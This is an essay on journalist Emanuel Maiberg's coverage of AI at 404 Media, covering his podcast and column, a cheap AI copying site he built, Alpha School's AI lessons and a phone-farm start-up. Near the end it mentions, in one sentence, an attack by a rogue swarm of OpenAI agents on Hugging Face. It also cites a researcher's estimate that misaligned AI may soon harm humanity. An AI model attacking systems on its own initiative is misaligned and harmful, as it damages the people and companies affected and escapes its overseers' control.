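# Emanuel Maiberg on AI in the 404 Media Podcast and the Behind the Blog column

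## The podcast, the column and how Maiberg describes his reporting

Emanuel Maiberg is a technology journalist and a co-founder of 404 Media, a news site about technology and the internet. He started out in video game journalism, began freelancing for Motherboard, Vice's technology section, in late 2014, and was its executive editor by 2023. Vice filed for bankruptcy that May, and in August Maiberg launched 404 Media with Motherboard colleagues Jason Koebler, Samantha Cole and Joseph Cox. Maiberg, who had sat on the Vice union's bargaining committee, told Hell Gate in a launch-day interview, *Ctrl + Alt + Delete*, that the four made up their minds when they saw what Vice's executives earned. The founders own the company in equal shares. Each put in $1,000, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *404 Media and the hopes of worker-owned journalism* (2024).

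Maiberg often covers AI. His first story for 404 Media was about a marketplace for AI porn of real people, and his biography there lists his interests as little-known communities and processes that shape technology, "troublemakers, and petty beefs." He also discusses these subjects less formally on a podcast and in a column called Behind the Blog.

### The two formats

The podcast comes out weekly. In a normal episode, one of the four explains a story from that week while the others ask questions. A second story follows after a break, and a third is only for paying subscribers. In 404 Media's *The AI Exodus Begins*, from July 2025, Maiberg first discusses a crackdown in the AI industry, Cole then discusses national park signs, and Koebler "rants about how AI will not save the media industry" in the subscriber segment. The podcast also has specials, and Maiberg hosts some interviews himself,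 including one that 404 Media lists on the video game *Marathon*.

Behind the Blog appears on Fridays. Each entry begins with the writer's first name in capitals and runs to a few paragraphs. The entries are meant to describe how the week's stories came together, but they also stray to other subjects. Cole (2026), in *Behind the Blog*, opened with *GTA VI* and the online fury over a famous hippo. Readers who don't pay often see only the first paragraph or two.

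Neither format is easy to quote from safely. Software generates the podcast transcripts and makes mistakes. The transcript of 404 Media's *Subscriber Comment Show*, from December 2024, gives the site's name as "4 zero four", spells Maiberg's first name with an extra m, and attributes the end of his sentence about Reddit's chatbot to Koebler. One copy of the transcript of that year's review episode at 404 Media has no speaker labels. The transcript of *Not an Internet Error*, from the public radio show On the Media, misspells his surname as "Mayberg".

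Bylines are even more misleading. Only entries headed EMANUEL can safely be attributed to Maiberg. The *Behind the Blog* column of 11 September 2026, *How to Talk About AI Doom*, carries all four founders' names, but it opens with Cox on the anniversary of the 2001 attacks and Cole on how Barbie's website handled them. Maiberg's name at the top is not enough to credit him with a view on AI doom. An early 2025 column advertises a discussion of "ChatGPT for journalism", but Maiberg's entry is about the television version of *Murderbot*.

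Maiberg's name is also missing from the recent columns of 23 October to 20 November 2026. On 13 November, Cole told readers that Maiberg had been on paternity leave.

### "Just do it"

Maiberg comes closest to describing his method in an entry he wrote shortly before that gap, in *Behind the Blog* on 18 September 2026. He had spent a couple of weeks looking into AI-generated music that appears on Spotify under the names of real artists, and the story had stalled. He wrote that he had forgotten that he needs to "just do it" when a story gives him trouble. He called this a defining feature of 404 Media and said it applies to reporting most of all.

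He clearly had plenty of material. He and other journalists had covered the fake tracks before, and he wrote that talking to any musician, or clicking around the platforms for a while, quickly turns up hundreds of examples. The free part of the entry ends with the story still unresolved, so I can only guess what stalled him. Too much material can stall a reporter, since there is always another example to collect and no obvious point at which to stop and write.

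Maiberg's "hundreds of examples" is an impression from someone who looks at this material for a living. It is probably right, but he gives no sample or count, so it is more useful as a description of how he works than as evidence. He starts from things anyone could find and tries them himself. Two years earlier, he had taken this approach almost as far as possible.

### A copy of 404 Media for $365.63

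Within months of 404 Media's launch, other sites were using AI to copy its stories. Micah Loewinger, who interviewed Cole for On the Media, described how sites with names like World Nation News ran 404 Media's investigations through AI rewording tools, reposted them and drew traffic from Google News. Cole said the copying began almost as soon as a story went up. The copied stories included Cox's article about AI-generated plagiarism on Google News. In January 2024 the four founders responded with a joint statement, *We Need Your Email Address*, and began requiring readers to register to read most articles.

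That June, Maiberg bought his own copying site. The Wall Street Journal and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, had both reported that freelancers on Fiverr, an online marketplace for small jobs, would build fake news sites cheaply. Jack Brewster, who wrote the Journal's article, had paid $105 for one that pushed a Senate candidate in Ohio. Maiberg instead wanted AI to do his job, since AI executives kept calling that inevitable. 404 Media published the result as *I Paid $365.63 to Replace 404 Media With AI*.

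Maiberg recounted in 404 Media that he searched Fiverr for "automated news" and found 471 freelancers. He picked Mohamed Sawah, whom NewsGuard had already linked to four AI-generated news sites. Sawah advertised a price of $100, then raised it to $250 because the basic package did not include AI. A year's hosting and the domain name, Prototype.Press, cost $59.88, and a plugin for WordPress, the publishing software, cost $42. Maiberg also paid tax and fees. 404 Media already had the access key for ChatGPT.

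The plugin watched the feeds of five outlets (404 Media, WIRED, The Verge, CNET and the innovation section of Forbes) and pulled in each new article. Maiberg never saw the instructions Sawah gave ChatGPT, but he inferred from the copy and the site's control panel that ChatGPT reworded each article. The plugin then posted the new version under a picture taken from the original. Maiberg spent less than an hour on the setup, and Sawah delivered two days later. On 17 June the site published 53 articles, while 404 Media's four founders together publish between two and six a day.

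Maiberg found the copies well written and could not find a factual error in them, but they had odder faults. A rewrite of one of his own stories kept mentioning what "the author" had stumbled upon, without naming him or linking to him. Another rewrite took his plain account of people making porn with an AI video generator and added a closing paragraph on "exciting possibilities" and the need for developers and users to work together, though he had written nothing of the kind. His colleagues thought the site was funny for about 30 seconds, until they noticed that it was also copying an investigation from WIRED. Maiberg then hid the site from the public.

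Little of this needed AI. The plugin had been on sale since March 2011 and had sold almost 40,000 copies. Before ChatGPT, its users paired it with an article "spinner", a program that swaps words for synonyms until a stolen text looks new. Maiberg concluded that generative AI, meaning systems that produce new text, images, audio or video, had made an old trade faster and better, and that the trade exists because Google search rewards endless cheap articles. The 2011 date supports his first point well.

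The experiment is weaker evidence about money. Prototype.Press had almost no visitors, so it could not test whether such sites make money. The article's figure is an informed estimate by one person, the search consultant AJ Kohn, who reckoned that a site might get 500,000 clicks before Google noticed and earn about $10,000 at $20 per thousand views.

Maiberg also concluded more broadly that a fully automated blog "will never be able to replace 404 Media". I don't think the experiment is enough to show that, and he seems partly aware of this, because later in the article he writes that these tools can't do so "at this point".

 

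Sawah did not build Prototype.Press to gather information, so it could not phone a source, receive a tip or read a court file. Its failure to break news follows from that design and is little evidence of what a system built for reporting could do. Maiberg's better argument is that stories depend on tips, trust and decades of experience, and a program that only rearranges finished articles has none of these.

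He took the experiment to the podcast the same week, as the first segment of an episode called *Replacing 404 Media with AI*. In its summary, 404 Media introduces it as "a fun one" and says the purpose is to show how easy it is to set up an AI click farm. The experiment fully supports that claim, which is narrower than the one about replacing journalists. The page has no transcript, so the article remains the better guide to what he thinks. In *Packaged and Repackaged*, the media critic Parker Molloy (2024) called the article brilliant and picked up the same point about cost, leading with the $365.

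### Choosing stories, and doubting them

Maiberg included responses in that article from nearly everyone he criticised. Sawah said that the generated content was "not that great" but not bad for the internet. The plugin's developer said that users are responsible for what they copy, and complained that people pirate his plugins too. Fiverr defended autoblogs that draw on open sources, and Google pointed to its March 2024 changes against spam. OpenAI did not respond. Column entries and podcast chat seldom include such responses. Koebler (2026), in *Behind the Blog*, warned readers to expect "disorganized, off the dome thoughts", a description that fits much of the format.

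Maiberg shows hesitation in the looser formats, the podcast and the column. In early 2025 Koebler reported that Instagram was showing users videos of murder and gore, and Meta apologised for what it called an error. Maiberg admitted in 404 Media's *Behind the Blog* that he had not thought the story was urgent when Koebler first raised it. One reason was that it is hard to tell whether a few users' complaints point to a widespread problem or only to what the algorithm shows those particular users. The other was that he had "become numb" to how bad Meta's platforms are. The first reason is a real difficulty with all reporting on personalised feeds, including his own. The second is a bias that readers of the finished articles would have no way of knowing about.

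He was just as open about a story on people who use AI to create influencers with Down syndrome and then sell fake nudes of them. The newsroom had mostly settled on the word "exploitative", but Maiberg wrote in *Behind the Blog* that he was still "grasping for the right way to describe" it.

Maiberg gets some of his leads from junk ads. On the December 2024 comment show he said he had started paying for YouTube to avoid ads, and a reader pointed out that one of those ads had led to his story on deepfake celebrity ads for erection pills. (A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not.) Maiberg agreed that he needs "to eat the dog food", and added that he used to look through the ads on Pornhub regularly, though the site is much cleaner now. Other leads come from covering the same few subjects for years. In November 2023, shortly before an earlier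 parental leave, he used *Behind the Blog* to list developments on beats he had followed since the launch. Among them was new funding for Civitai, a site for sharing AI image models, just after it began offering bounties for models of real people. Readers also supply some leads, and the copy-site article includes a request for tips about AI-generated websites.

Traffic plays a smaller part in Maiberg's work than it did at Vice, where he kept an eye on Chartbeat, a program that counts readers in real time, for most of the day. In a mid-2024 *Behind the Blog*, he wrote that 404 Media sets no traffic goals, though he still checks the numbers because he likes to see what people read and where they come from. He has written less about headlines. 404 Media lists a column called *Is This Headline 'Clickbait'?* under his name, but the listing doesn't show who wrote about that question. In the copy-site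 article, he wrote that most people read the headline, the summary line and perhaps the first words of a few paragraphs, and conceded that Prototype.Press was "arguably serviceable" for that kind of reading.

He also uses the commentary to generalise. In August 2026, he suggested in *Behind the Blog* that a change of policy at Spotify might mean "we're approaching peak AI slop", slop being cheap AI-generated material that people publish in bulk for attention or money. He would need figures and a second opinion to make that claim in a news article, but in the column he can offer it as a possibility.

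### AI and his own trade

Maiberg has said little about using AI tools for his own work. The copy-site article mentions, without elaborating, that 404 Media keeps a ChatGPT key "for reporting reasons". His longest interview about the business, with the video game site Aftermath, doesn't address this. In the part printed by Grayson (2024), in *The Ups And Downs Of Growing An Independent News Site*, he talks about budgets, burnout and the relief of being in control, and compares himself to a nervous flyer who has finally got into the cockpit.

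Maiberg has said more about AI companies using his work. On the comment show, he read out a reader's question about who would keep contributing to sites like Reddit or YouTube, knowing that it feeds the machines that may replace them. "I have done the math," Maiberg said, though he gave no figures. Subscribers pay him to publish, and he thinks that makes publishing worthwhile even if an AI model may train on his work. He was bothered about people who get nothing in return. He reads a forum where plumbers share years of training with strangers for free, and he could imagine them stopping once their answers were used to build a plumbing assistant. Koebler was less worried about AI training than about what the models produce. He argued that a plumber will stop posting when thousands of AI-generated comments surround his own.

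Both worries affect Maiberg's work. He said on the same show that a lot of 404 Media's reporting involves looking through public discussions on Reddit and YouTube. YouTube had begun offering video makers AI-written replies to their viewers, and a reader had emailed him about the long, personal comments that people leave under old songs. If generated text fills those threads, he loses a place to find stories. He said he could imagine looking back fondly on the days when "it was actual people being toxic as opposed to bots being toxic".

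## Judging AI by what people do with it

A reporter who finds stories in junk ads and old comment threads will tend to judge AI by what turns up there. Maiberg defended the habit in the Year in Review episode, which 404 Media recorded on 16 December 2024. He was talking off the cuff and never numbered his points, but they come to this:

1. Debates about whether AI will bring utopia or destroy the world are remote from what 404 Media does. On whether it will destroy the world, his answer was "I don't know."
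2. Anyone can see what people do with AI today.
3. Most of what he sees is bad. His examples were nonconsensual AI porn and the damage to Google's search results and Google Books.
4. So 404 Media should keep reporting on present uses, where he thinks its work is most useful.

The first two points are enough to support the fourth. Even if most uses of AI were admirable, four reporters could still do better by describing them than by guessing when superintelligence will arrive. The third point is part of a bolder claim Maiberg made later in the same conversation, that the result of the technology had "overwhelmingly" been slop. That is a verdict on generative AI as a whole, so it needs far more evidence than a rule about what to cover.

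He left open the question of whether AI could cause human extinction, which some critics of the industry consider settled. Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026), in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, treat AI doomers (an informal and often dismissive name for people who think advanced AI may destroy humanity) and AI boosters as fundamentally alike. Maiberg did not go that far in 2024, and the September 2026 column on AI doom doesn't make clear whether he has since.

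### Fake, real, or both

The conversation started from *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, a column that the technology journalist Casey Newton published in Platformer on 5 December. Newton divided AI's critics into two camps. Outside commentators, he wrote, tend to believe that AI "is fake and sucks". In their view, large language models can't become superintelligent, progress is slowing, and investors will probably never get their money back. People who build or study the systems tend to believe that AI is "real and dangerous", and Newton sided with them.

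He used "real" to mean a genuine innovation that would probably sustain a large and profitable industry. He pointed to ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users, the $250 billion that tech companies planned to spend on AI infrastructure the next year, and a list of uses he had collected. He accused the sceptics of taking comfort in the prospect of a crash and so failing to prepare for systems that work.

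Maiberg found nothing "terribly wrong" with this as an account of the two extremes, though he thought most people stood somewhere between them. Benjamin Riley, in a reply that Willison (2024) linked to, counted at least nine kinds of sceptic. Maiberg said the best rebuttal came from Edward Ongweso Jr., a former Motherboard colleague. In *The phony comforts of useful idiots*, Ongweso (2024) called Newton's framework "at best useless" and accused him of following user numbers and product launches while neglecting the industry's finances and the harms it already does. Maiberg took a simpler point from the essay, that a system can be fake and dangerous at once. Ongweso credits that point to Gary Marcus, the psychologist whom Newton had cast as the leading sceptic. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus also objected that sceptics tend to document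 risks.

Maiberg gave the example of a company that buys an AI program to judge job applications and uses it even though it is bad at the task. People still miss out on jobs because of it. Maiberg then read out a definition by Ali Alkhatib, which A Working Library also reproduces: AI is "an ideological project to shift authority and autonomy away from individuals" and towards centralised power. A discriminatory AI filter may do nothing that older filtering software didn't do, Maiberg said, but calling it AI lets the HR department and the chief executive blame the program.

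The example is enough to refute the idea that only AI that works can do harm. It is a weaker objection to Newton's column, because Newton defined "real" by the market, not by accuracy, so a faulty program that thousands of employers pay for would count. It does weaken his charge that sceptics overlook danger, since someone who thinks a hiring program is junk has a good reason to look for the people it turned away. But Maiberg named no product or applicant, so the case is only a possibility, and it would take reporting to find out how common it is.

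### "Technology but good"

Maiberg also said the accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible with little restriction, had "definitely won" their argument with safety advocates. He named Elon Musk and Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests heavily in AI companies. As evidence, he said such people were in power and controlled the companies.

That is evidence that they had power, but it doesn't show that they had persuaded anyone, and the argument came back. In September 2026 a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, in a post that drew 159 million views. Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, described existential risk as a former fringe obsession that had become "all anyone is talking about". Two months later Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quoted the safety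 researcher Buck Shlegeris, who saw maybe a 20% chance that misaligned AI would stop people from living normally within a year, because they were dead, enslaved or caught up in the damage. When Wennerberg asked at a tech critic's book talk why the people who fear extinction and the people who protest against data centres seem so disconnected, the audience laughed. The distance that Maiberg described in 2024 had not gone away, even if he declared a winner too early.

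It bothered Maiberg that only the winners were optimistic about technology. He wanted a critic to ask "what is technology but good?", and said he would be glad to have a robot that did his chores. Cox asked whether the reason nobody took that position was that good uses don't exist. Maiberg thought it was partly because critics recoil from whatever Andreessen says and partly because there isn't "a ton of good examples".

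Newton had printed ten examples eleven days earlier, in the column they were discussing. Not all are obviously good (one is that hundreds of thousands of people had formed intimate relationships with chatbots), but software that reproduces the lost voice of a patient with ALS is at least as good an example as a robot that does the washing-up. So "no one" was wrong, though Maiberg could fairly have said that a list of good uses is not a plan for getting more of them, and that the people with plans were mostly investors.

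### Alpha School

Alpha School, a chain of American private schools, markets itself as this kind of good technology. Pupils spend two hours a day on core subjects with software that adapts to each child, and the rest of the day in workshops on skills like public speaking or starting a business. Tuition at most campuses runs from $40,000 to $75,000 a year, according to Scientific American's *Alpha School wants AI to teach a billion kids. Should it?*, and the company planned to have about 50 campuses by autumn 2026. Linda McMahon, the US education secretary, visited one in Texas and praised it.

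Maiberg investigated Alpha for 404 Media's *Students Are Being Treated Like Guinea Pigs* and explained the story in February 2026 on the podcast episode *Inside an AI-Powered School*. He talked to three former employees and obtained a snapshot of the company's Workflowy, a shared note-taking tool in which staff recorded their work and what was going wrong.

Staff gave a language model source material and had it generate a course with multiple-choice questions. At least one question in AlphaRead, the company's reading app, was impossible to get right because pupils had to complete a sentence and none of the four options made sense. Employees knew about the problem and wrote that such material did "more harm than good". Other questions taught little because a pupil could answer them from one paragraph without understanding the article. The company also used AI to review the questions, and its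 stated goal was a system with "no human in the loop". Former employees told Maiberg that it was removing people from the process wherever it could.

He also found instructions to copy other companies' teaching material. Managers told staff to sign up to learning sites with personal email addresses, so that the sites would not ban Alpha after noticing that one company was scraping them. Khan Academy appears to have been a major target, and Albert.io cut Alpha off for breaking its terms. WIRED had already reported a similar break with IXL, and *Five Stories Buried in WIRED's Bombshell Alpha School Investigation* (Underwood, 2025) reproduces IXL's statement.

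Alpha's surveillance is harder to excuse as a start-up's impatience. The company tracked pupils' mouse movements, the websites they visited and their time on each task, and recorded them on video. Underwood quotes WIRED on a girl filmed by the system at home in her pyjamas, talking to her younger sister. Maiberg found a spreadsheet of pupils' names, grades and classes, with links to recordings of their tutoring sessions. Anyone with the link could open all of it.

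Alpha responded to the report in a statement, which WFAE's *Investigation finds faulty lesson plans and unhappy students* (2026) printed beside an interview with Maiberg. In it, the company said it "strongly disputes the inaccurate and misleading claims" but didn't say which claims were wrong. A spokesperson later told Scientific American that the company's learning scientists spend their days "poking holes in everything constantly".

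Maiberg was kinder to Alpha on the podcast than the headline suggests. He did not think the school irredeemable, and he could see why parents wanted it, since he has a two-year-old and is already thinking about schools. He also accepted that it "does produce good results", because nobody he spoke to disputed that its pupils score in the top 2% nationally. He probably conceded too much about the results. Andrew McEachin, who helped develop the tests, told Scientific American that the scores may reflect who attends the school, and a school that charges $40,000 selects its pupils largely by price. *Wealthy parents pay $75,000 for Alpha's two-hour AI school day* (Arshad, November 2026) reported from internal data that only 42% of pupils had met Alpha's own "2x" learning goal in maths and reading.

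He complained that Alpha had come to treat AI as "a magic bullet". Research on tutoring software mostly supports him. Scientific American cites a 2025 review of 28 studies, covering nearly 5,000 schoolchildren, in which AI tutoring generally helped but had a negligible advantage over non-AI software that also made pupils work actively. The one large exception is a randomised experiment at Harvard, where physics students who used an AI tutor prepared by their professors had median gains more than twice those of students in an active-learning class. AI tutoring can evidently work very well when experts prepare it, which is a reason to worry about a company that wants to remove people from the process.

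### Ten percent, and a second pass

Maiberg said on the podcast that there were "indications" that the faults occur at least 10% of the time. He added that all large language models hallucinate (produce false or senseless output) at that rate.

If each question has a 10% chance of being faulty, independently of the others, a child given a set of 20 has about a 12% chance of getting no faulty questions (0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times). Nearly nine sets in ten would contain at least one faulty question. This result depends heavily on independence. If all the faults fell in the same tenth of the sets, the other nine-tenths would be clean, and a person could find the bad batches and throw them out.

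The same arithmetic shows when a second AI pass helps. Suppose the reviewing model keeps every good question and rejects 90% of the faulty ones it can recognise. The 90% is illustrative, as Alpha has published no such figure.

| Faults the reviewer can recognise | Faulty questions left | Sets of 20 with no fault |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 10% | 12% |
| All of them | 1.1% | 80% |
| Half of them | 5.8% | 31% |
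| None of them | 10% | 12% |

A second reviewer whose errors are independent would raise the 80% to about 98%. But if the models all miss the same half of the faults, further passes can't raise the share of clean sets above about 34%.

Cox said on the episode that he couldn't understand why anyone would check AI with AI. Maiberg answered that it obviously wouldn't work and that many people had tried and failed, but he didn't name any. His claim is wrong as a general rule. According to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches*, PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, shipped emergency fixes in October 2026 for two critical flaws that security researchers had reported after audits with OpenAI and Google models. People had written that code, so there was no special reason to expect the models to miss the same flaws.

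Alpha's arrangement is closer to the bad rows of the table, because a language model checks a language model's work. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that on one popular set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies. So Maiberg had good reason to distrust Alpha's check. A better check would have a model answer each question several times without the answer key, and send any question that got varying answers to a person. That would catch many impossible questions, but probably few shallow ones.

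His claim about all language models is wrong for a simpler reason, which is that hallucination rates vary by model and task. OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini gives rates of 33% and 48%, respectively, on a test of facts about people, compared with 16% for the older o1. Results on that test are a poor guide to how often a model writes a broken reading question. The staff's notes are much better evidence about Alpha than any general figure, and Maiberg could have left the general figure out without weakening his case.

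### A skewed sample and a moving target

Anyone who looks for harm will find more of it than a neutral observer would. 404 Media gets tips about abuse and fraud, and slop is made to be seen, while a person who asks ChatGPT to explain a lease leaves nothing for a reporter to find. So we can infer little about how common bad uses are from the ones Maiberg sees. Newton's list is slanted the other way, because he deliberately left out the uses Platformer readers already knew about. Those were "cheating on homework, drawing bad art, polluting the web", which is a fair description of Maiberg's beat.

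Maiberg's best defence is that reporting on harm doesn't depend on proportions. Strangers could access the recordings of Alpha's pupils however many lessons went well, and he said that 404 Media covers bad examples because it wants to have a positive effect. This supports his rule about what to cover, but not his use of "overwhelmingly", which is a claim about proportions. Testing that claim requires asking users. Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 American and British scientists for *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026). The scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and nearly half used it every day.

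Newton also objected that the sceptics are "staring at the floor" of what AI can do while its makers raise the ceiling. Marcus had mocked GPT-3 for absurd answers to everyday problems, and GPT-4 got the same problems right. Marcus replied that the newer models had presumably trained on his published examples and that the general weaknesses remained. The objection applies less to Maiberg than to Marcus, because Maiberg described how people were using AI and didn't predict what the models would never do. A better model next year also doesn't help a pupil who faces an impossible question now.

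But when Maiberg said in 2024 that "what is actually happening" was ugly images on Facebook, he was describing only the AI output that a person scrolling through Facebook could see. By late 2026 that was plainly too small a part to judge the technology by. That October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

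Newton and Roose (2026), in *Introducing Machine Gods*, now call their approach "AI realism", which is close to the word Cox used in the 2024 episode to describe 404 Media's coverage. *Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR* (2026) reports that the warnings they take seriously include those that followed an attack by a rogue swarm of OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A reporter can cover an attack that has already happened without taking a view on extinction, so Maiberg's rule of covering what AI actually does would now take him into part of the debate that he set aside in 2024 as too remote.

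## AI slop, who pays for it and when it might recede

Maiberg's use of "AI slop" covers readable books as well as the ugly Facebook pictures many people associate with the term. Cox asked him what he meant by it in February 2025, on an episode of 404 Media's podcast about AI-generated books in public libraries. Maiberg said the books were "definitely readable" because language models are good at producing readable text. He had looked through a cookbook for people with fatty livers and a couple of celebrity biographies, and found nothing horrible in them. He still called the biographies trash, because someone had churned them out and a reader who wanted a proper biography of Taylor Swift would have wasted their time.

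By October he was using the term more loosely. In that month's 404 Media episode *Grokipedia Is Cringe*, he complained that AI was intruding on every part of life, from street advertising to ordering food. People were getting slop in the sense of AI-generated media, he said, "but also, like, AI companies, ads for AI companies". He may only have meant that the two arrive together. If he meant that both are slop, the word now covers two different things. A human may have designed an AI company's poster, and the product may be good, while someone who generates liver cookbooks at home has no AI company to advertise. A music service can also detect generated songs and stop recommending them, but the posters would remain. The two are alike in that nobody asked for them, but that is true of most advertising.

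Koebler did much of 404 Media's reporting on slop on social media, and Maiberg credited him for it in the October episode. Koebler spent months investigating for *Facebook is the 'Zombie Internet'*, and in *AI-Powered TikTok Hustlers* he explained how people were flooding TikTok and Instagram with automatically generated videos, some very profitably. He also reported the story on YouTube's "boring history" videos, which he and Maiberg discussed on another episode. Maiberg has been more interested in the people who have to clean up the slop. He said in February 2025 that he wanted to hear from those "on the front line", such as librarians and Wikipedia editors. He has also explained where the slop comes from, an explanation he arrived at through a company he didn't at first believe was real.

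### A phone farm with a price list

The company, Doublespeed, offered on its website to "orchestrate actions on thousands of social accounts". AI would create the accounts and the posts, and clients would use them to promote their products. Maiberg found this so audacious that he suspected a hoax by MSCHF, a company that launches fake products to mock Silicon Valley.

Maiberg reported in *a16z-Backed Startup Sells Thousands of ‘Synthetic Influencers’ to Manipulate Social Media* (2025) that he got into the company's dashboard, read its official Discord server, and listened to a podcast interview with cofounder Zuhair Lakhani. He also found an account promoting apps on TikTok. Lakhani was open about the operation. Wilkins, in *AI “Phone Farm” Startup Gets Funding from Marc Andreessen*, reproduces a post from two days before Maiberg's article in which Lakhani wrote "Yes, we built a phone farm".

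A phone farm is a bank of real smartphones used to imitate human users. Platforms look for signs that a program is running an account, and a physical phone gives fewer of them. According to Maiberg's article, Doublespeed also "warmed up" its accounts by using them a little first so that they wouldn't look new. A person did the last 5% of the work on each post. The company offered to turn one video into a hundred slightly different versions, varied enough to "avoid suppression", and said that it used the most successful posts as training data for the next. Clients paid between $1,500 and $7,500 a month. The top plan allowed 3,000 posts, or $2.50 each.

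The platforms call this inauthentic behavior, meaning accounts that fake identity or popularity, such as networks of bots. A Reddit spokesperson told Maiberg that the service would break Reddit's terms. TikTok, Meta and X did not respond.

Doublespeed's money came from Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm, which has also funded Civitai. Andreessen sits on Meta's board, and Maiberg said on the podcast that it was "really crazy" for him to fund a start-up whose entire goal was to get around Meta's policy. Maiberg overstated a real conflict of interest. Doublespeed was running only on TikTok then, and had only internal demonstrations for Instagram. The $1 million also came through the firm's start-up programme, and Maiberg's reporting does not show that Andreessen chose the company himself.

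It is unclear whether the service worked. Lakhani claimed that one client had got 4.7 million views in under four weeks from 15 accounts. Maiberg found that hard to believe after seeing a profile, and said, "I'm not sure at this point who they're convincing." The profile had no AI-generated influencer, only still photographs of real people with their faces out of view, which he assumed were stolen from other accounts. Some of the posts were identical. One of the apps it promoted taught languages, and another seemed to give people points for checking in at restaurants.

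Both men could be right. A company that makes a hundred versions of everything and copies the winners will produce mostly losers, so a profile someone finds by chance will probably look bad even if the best posts do very well. The service also wouldn't need to achieve much to be worthwhile for a client, since at the top price, 4.7 million views in a month would cost about $1.60 per thousand. But Lakhani was selling the service, and a view doesn't show that anyone was persuaded, or even that a person was watching.

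Hackers later provided better evidence about Doublespeed than its founder had. 404 Media's *Hack Reveals the a16z-Backed Phone Farm Flooding TikTok With AI Influencers* describes a hacker who could take control of more than 1,000 of the company's phones. Doublespeed was managing at least hundreds of accounts, which often promoted products without disclosing that the posts were ads. The hacker said he had reported the flaw on 31 October, a week after Maiberg's first article, and still had access when 404 Media published the story. The story apparently came out in December, since Schneier (2025) quoted it on the 19th of that month in *AI Advertising Company Hacked*. In 2026 Maiberg reported another break-in, at least the second, in 404 Media's *Hacker Compromises a16z-Backed Phone Farm, Tries to Post Memes*, this time by a hacker who tried to make the accounts call a16z the "antichrist".

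The hacks showed that the phones existed, but not whether the accounts could run themselves. The accounts still needed human input in July 2026, according to Gizmodo's *The New Meta for Silicon Valley Startups Is Nihilism*, which also repeats the company's claim that about 6,000 companies were on its waiting list.

### Twenty bets

While checking that Doublespeed was real, Maiberg came across Speedrun, the a16z accelerator that had funded it. The 12-week course gives each start-up up to $1 million along with advice and introductions. Maiberg read through the list of start-ups and found that almost all of them were AI companies. One made a Bible-quoting "AI buddy" called Lenny. Another, Zingroll, was a streaming service for AI-generated films, and when Maiberg visited, one of its top trending titles was about the Hamas attack of 7 October. He listed more of the ideas, including AI coworkers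 and an autonomous recruiting firm, in 404 Media's *a16z Is Funding a 'Speedrun' to AI-Generated Hell on Earth*.

On the podcast, Maiberg said AI is everywhere because a firm like a16z has a great deal of money and is betting that one of these companies will succeed, knowing that 90 or 95% of them won't. Until the market settles which ones survive, he said, everyone else has to put up with the results.

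The arithmetic behind this is sound. Suppose a fund puts $1 million into each of 20 start-ups. Nineteen lose everything, and one returns a hundred times the investment. The fund gets back $100 million on the $20 million it spent, a profit of $80 million. It would break even if the winner returned only twentyfold. All 20 products have reached the public, and the fund loses at most $1 million on each bad one, however much trouble the product has caused other people.

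But products usually fail because few people want them, so the 19 failures may reach very few people. A Bible chatbot that nobody downloads doesn't intrude on anyone, and Zingroll's films can bother only people who visit Zingroll. Maiberg's account fits Doublespeed much better, because its posts reach people who never chose to use it.

Doublespeed also shows why waiting for the market may not help. The companies that buy its posts will stay if the posts bring in business. The people its fake accounts mislead aren't customers, so they can't take their money elsewhere. Doublespeed could therefore easily be the one winner in 20.

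A further difficulty is that accelerators existed long before the flood of AI. Maiberg said that Silicon Valley has always worked this way, and that Speedrun was "more of the same". A practice that hasn't changed can't by itself explain why AI was suddenly everywhere in 2025. He could answer that accelerators used to bet on many kinds of company and now bet almost entirely on AI. That would explain the advertisements and the strange products, but much less of the slop in the narrower sense, since most of it needs no investor.

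Koebler's reporting suggests that the platforms pay for AI slop. At a live panel without Maiberg, released as 404 Media's *How AI Is Destroying the Internet* (2026), Koebler said that many people who make this material are trying to go viral and earn money from ad impressions. Dexter Thomas, another panellist, had contacted the makers of fake videos in which firefighters rescued baby bears from the Los Angeles fires. They were Russian and had no stake in the fires. When the fires faded from the news, they tried videos about Gaza, and when those flopped, they went back to cute animals.

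So the audience was choosing the subject, and some viewers didn't mind being fooled. Thomas described viewers who learned that a rescue was fake and replied that something like it must be happening somewhere. Maiberg's explanation doesn't account for these viewers, or for Doublespeed's clients, who wanted cheap promotion before any investor offered to supply it.

Cheap tools matter at least as much, as Maiberg's own copying site showed in 2024. Investors may still have contributed indirectly, if their money kept the tools cheap. In 404 Media's *The Tokenpocalypse Is Here*, from July 2026, Cox described companies scrambling to cut their AI use after providers began charging by the token, the small unit of text that models process and generate. Higher prices hurt a business with thousands of employees who use AI all day, but they would hardly deter someone who only needs enough text for one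 short cookbook.

### Library loans, search answers and seeds

The cookbook came from Hoopla, which supplies ebooks to public libraries. Maiberg explained in the February 2025 episode that librarians choose the titles they want from Hoopla's competitor, OverDrive, while Hoopla gives readers almost its whole catalogue and charges the library for each loan. Librarians can cap the price of a loan but have little other control over what people borrow. So when a reader borrows an AI-generated biography by mistake, taxpayers pay for the loan.

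Maiberg's evidence came mainly from librarians, who told him that readers were borrowing such books and complaining. He also checked the liver cookbook's author, "Magda Tangi", whose portrait showed one earring that didn't quite meet her ear. Software from the detection company Reality Defender estimated an 85% chance that the portrait was AI-generated. He relied on his own reading to judge the text, which is less reliable, but the librarians' complaints don't depend on it. Every librarian he talked to singled out one publisher, IRB Media, for offering more book summaries than any company could plausibly write so quickly.

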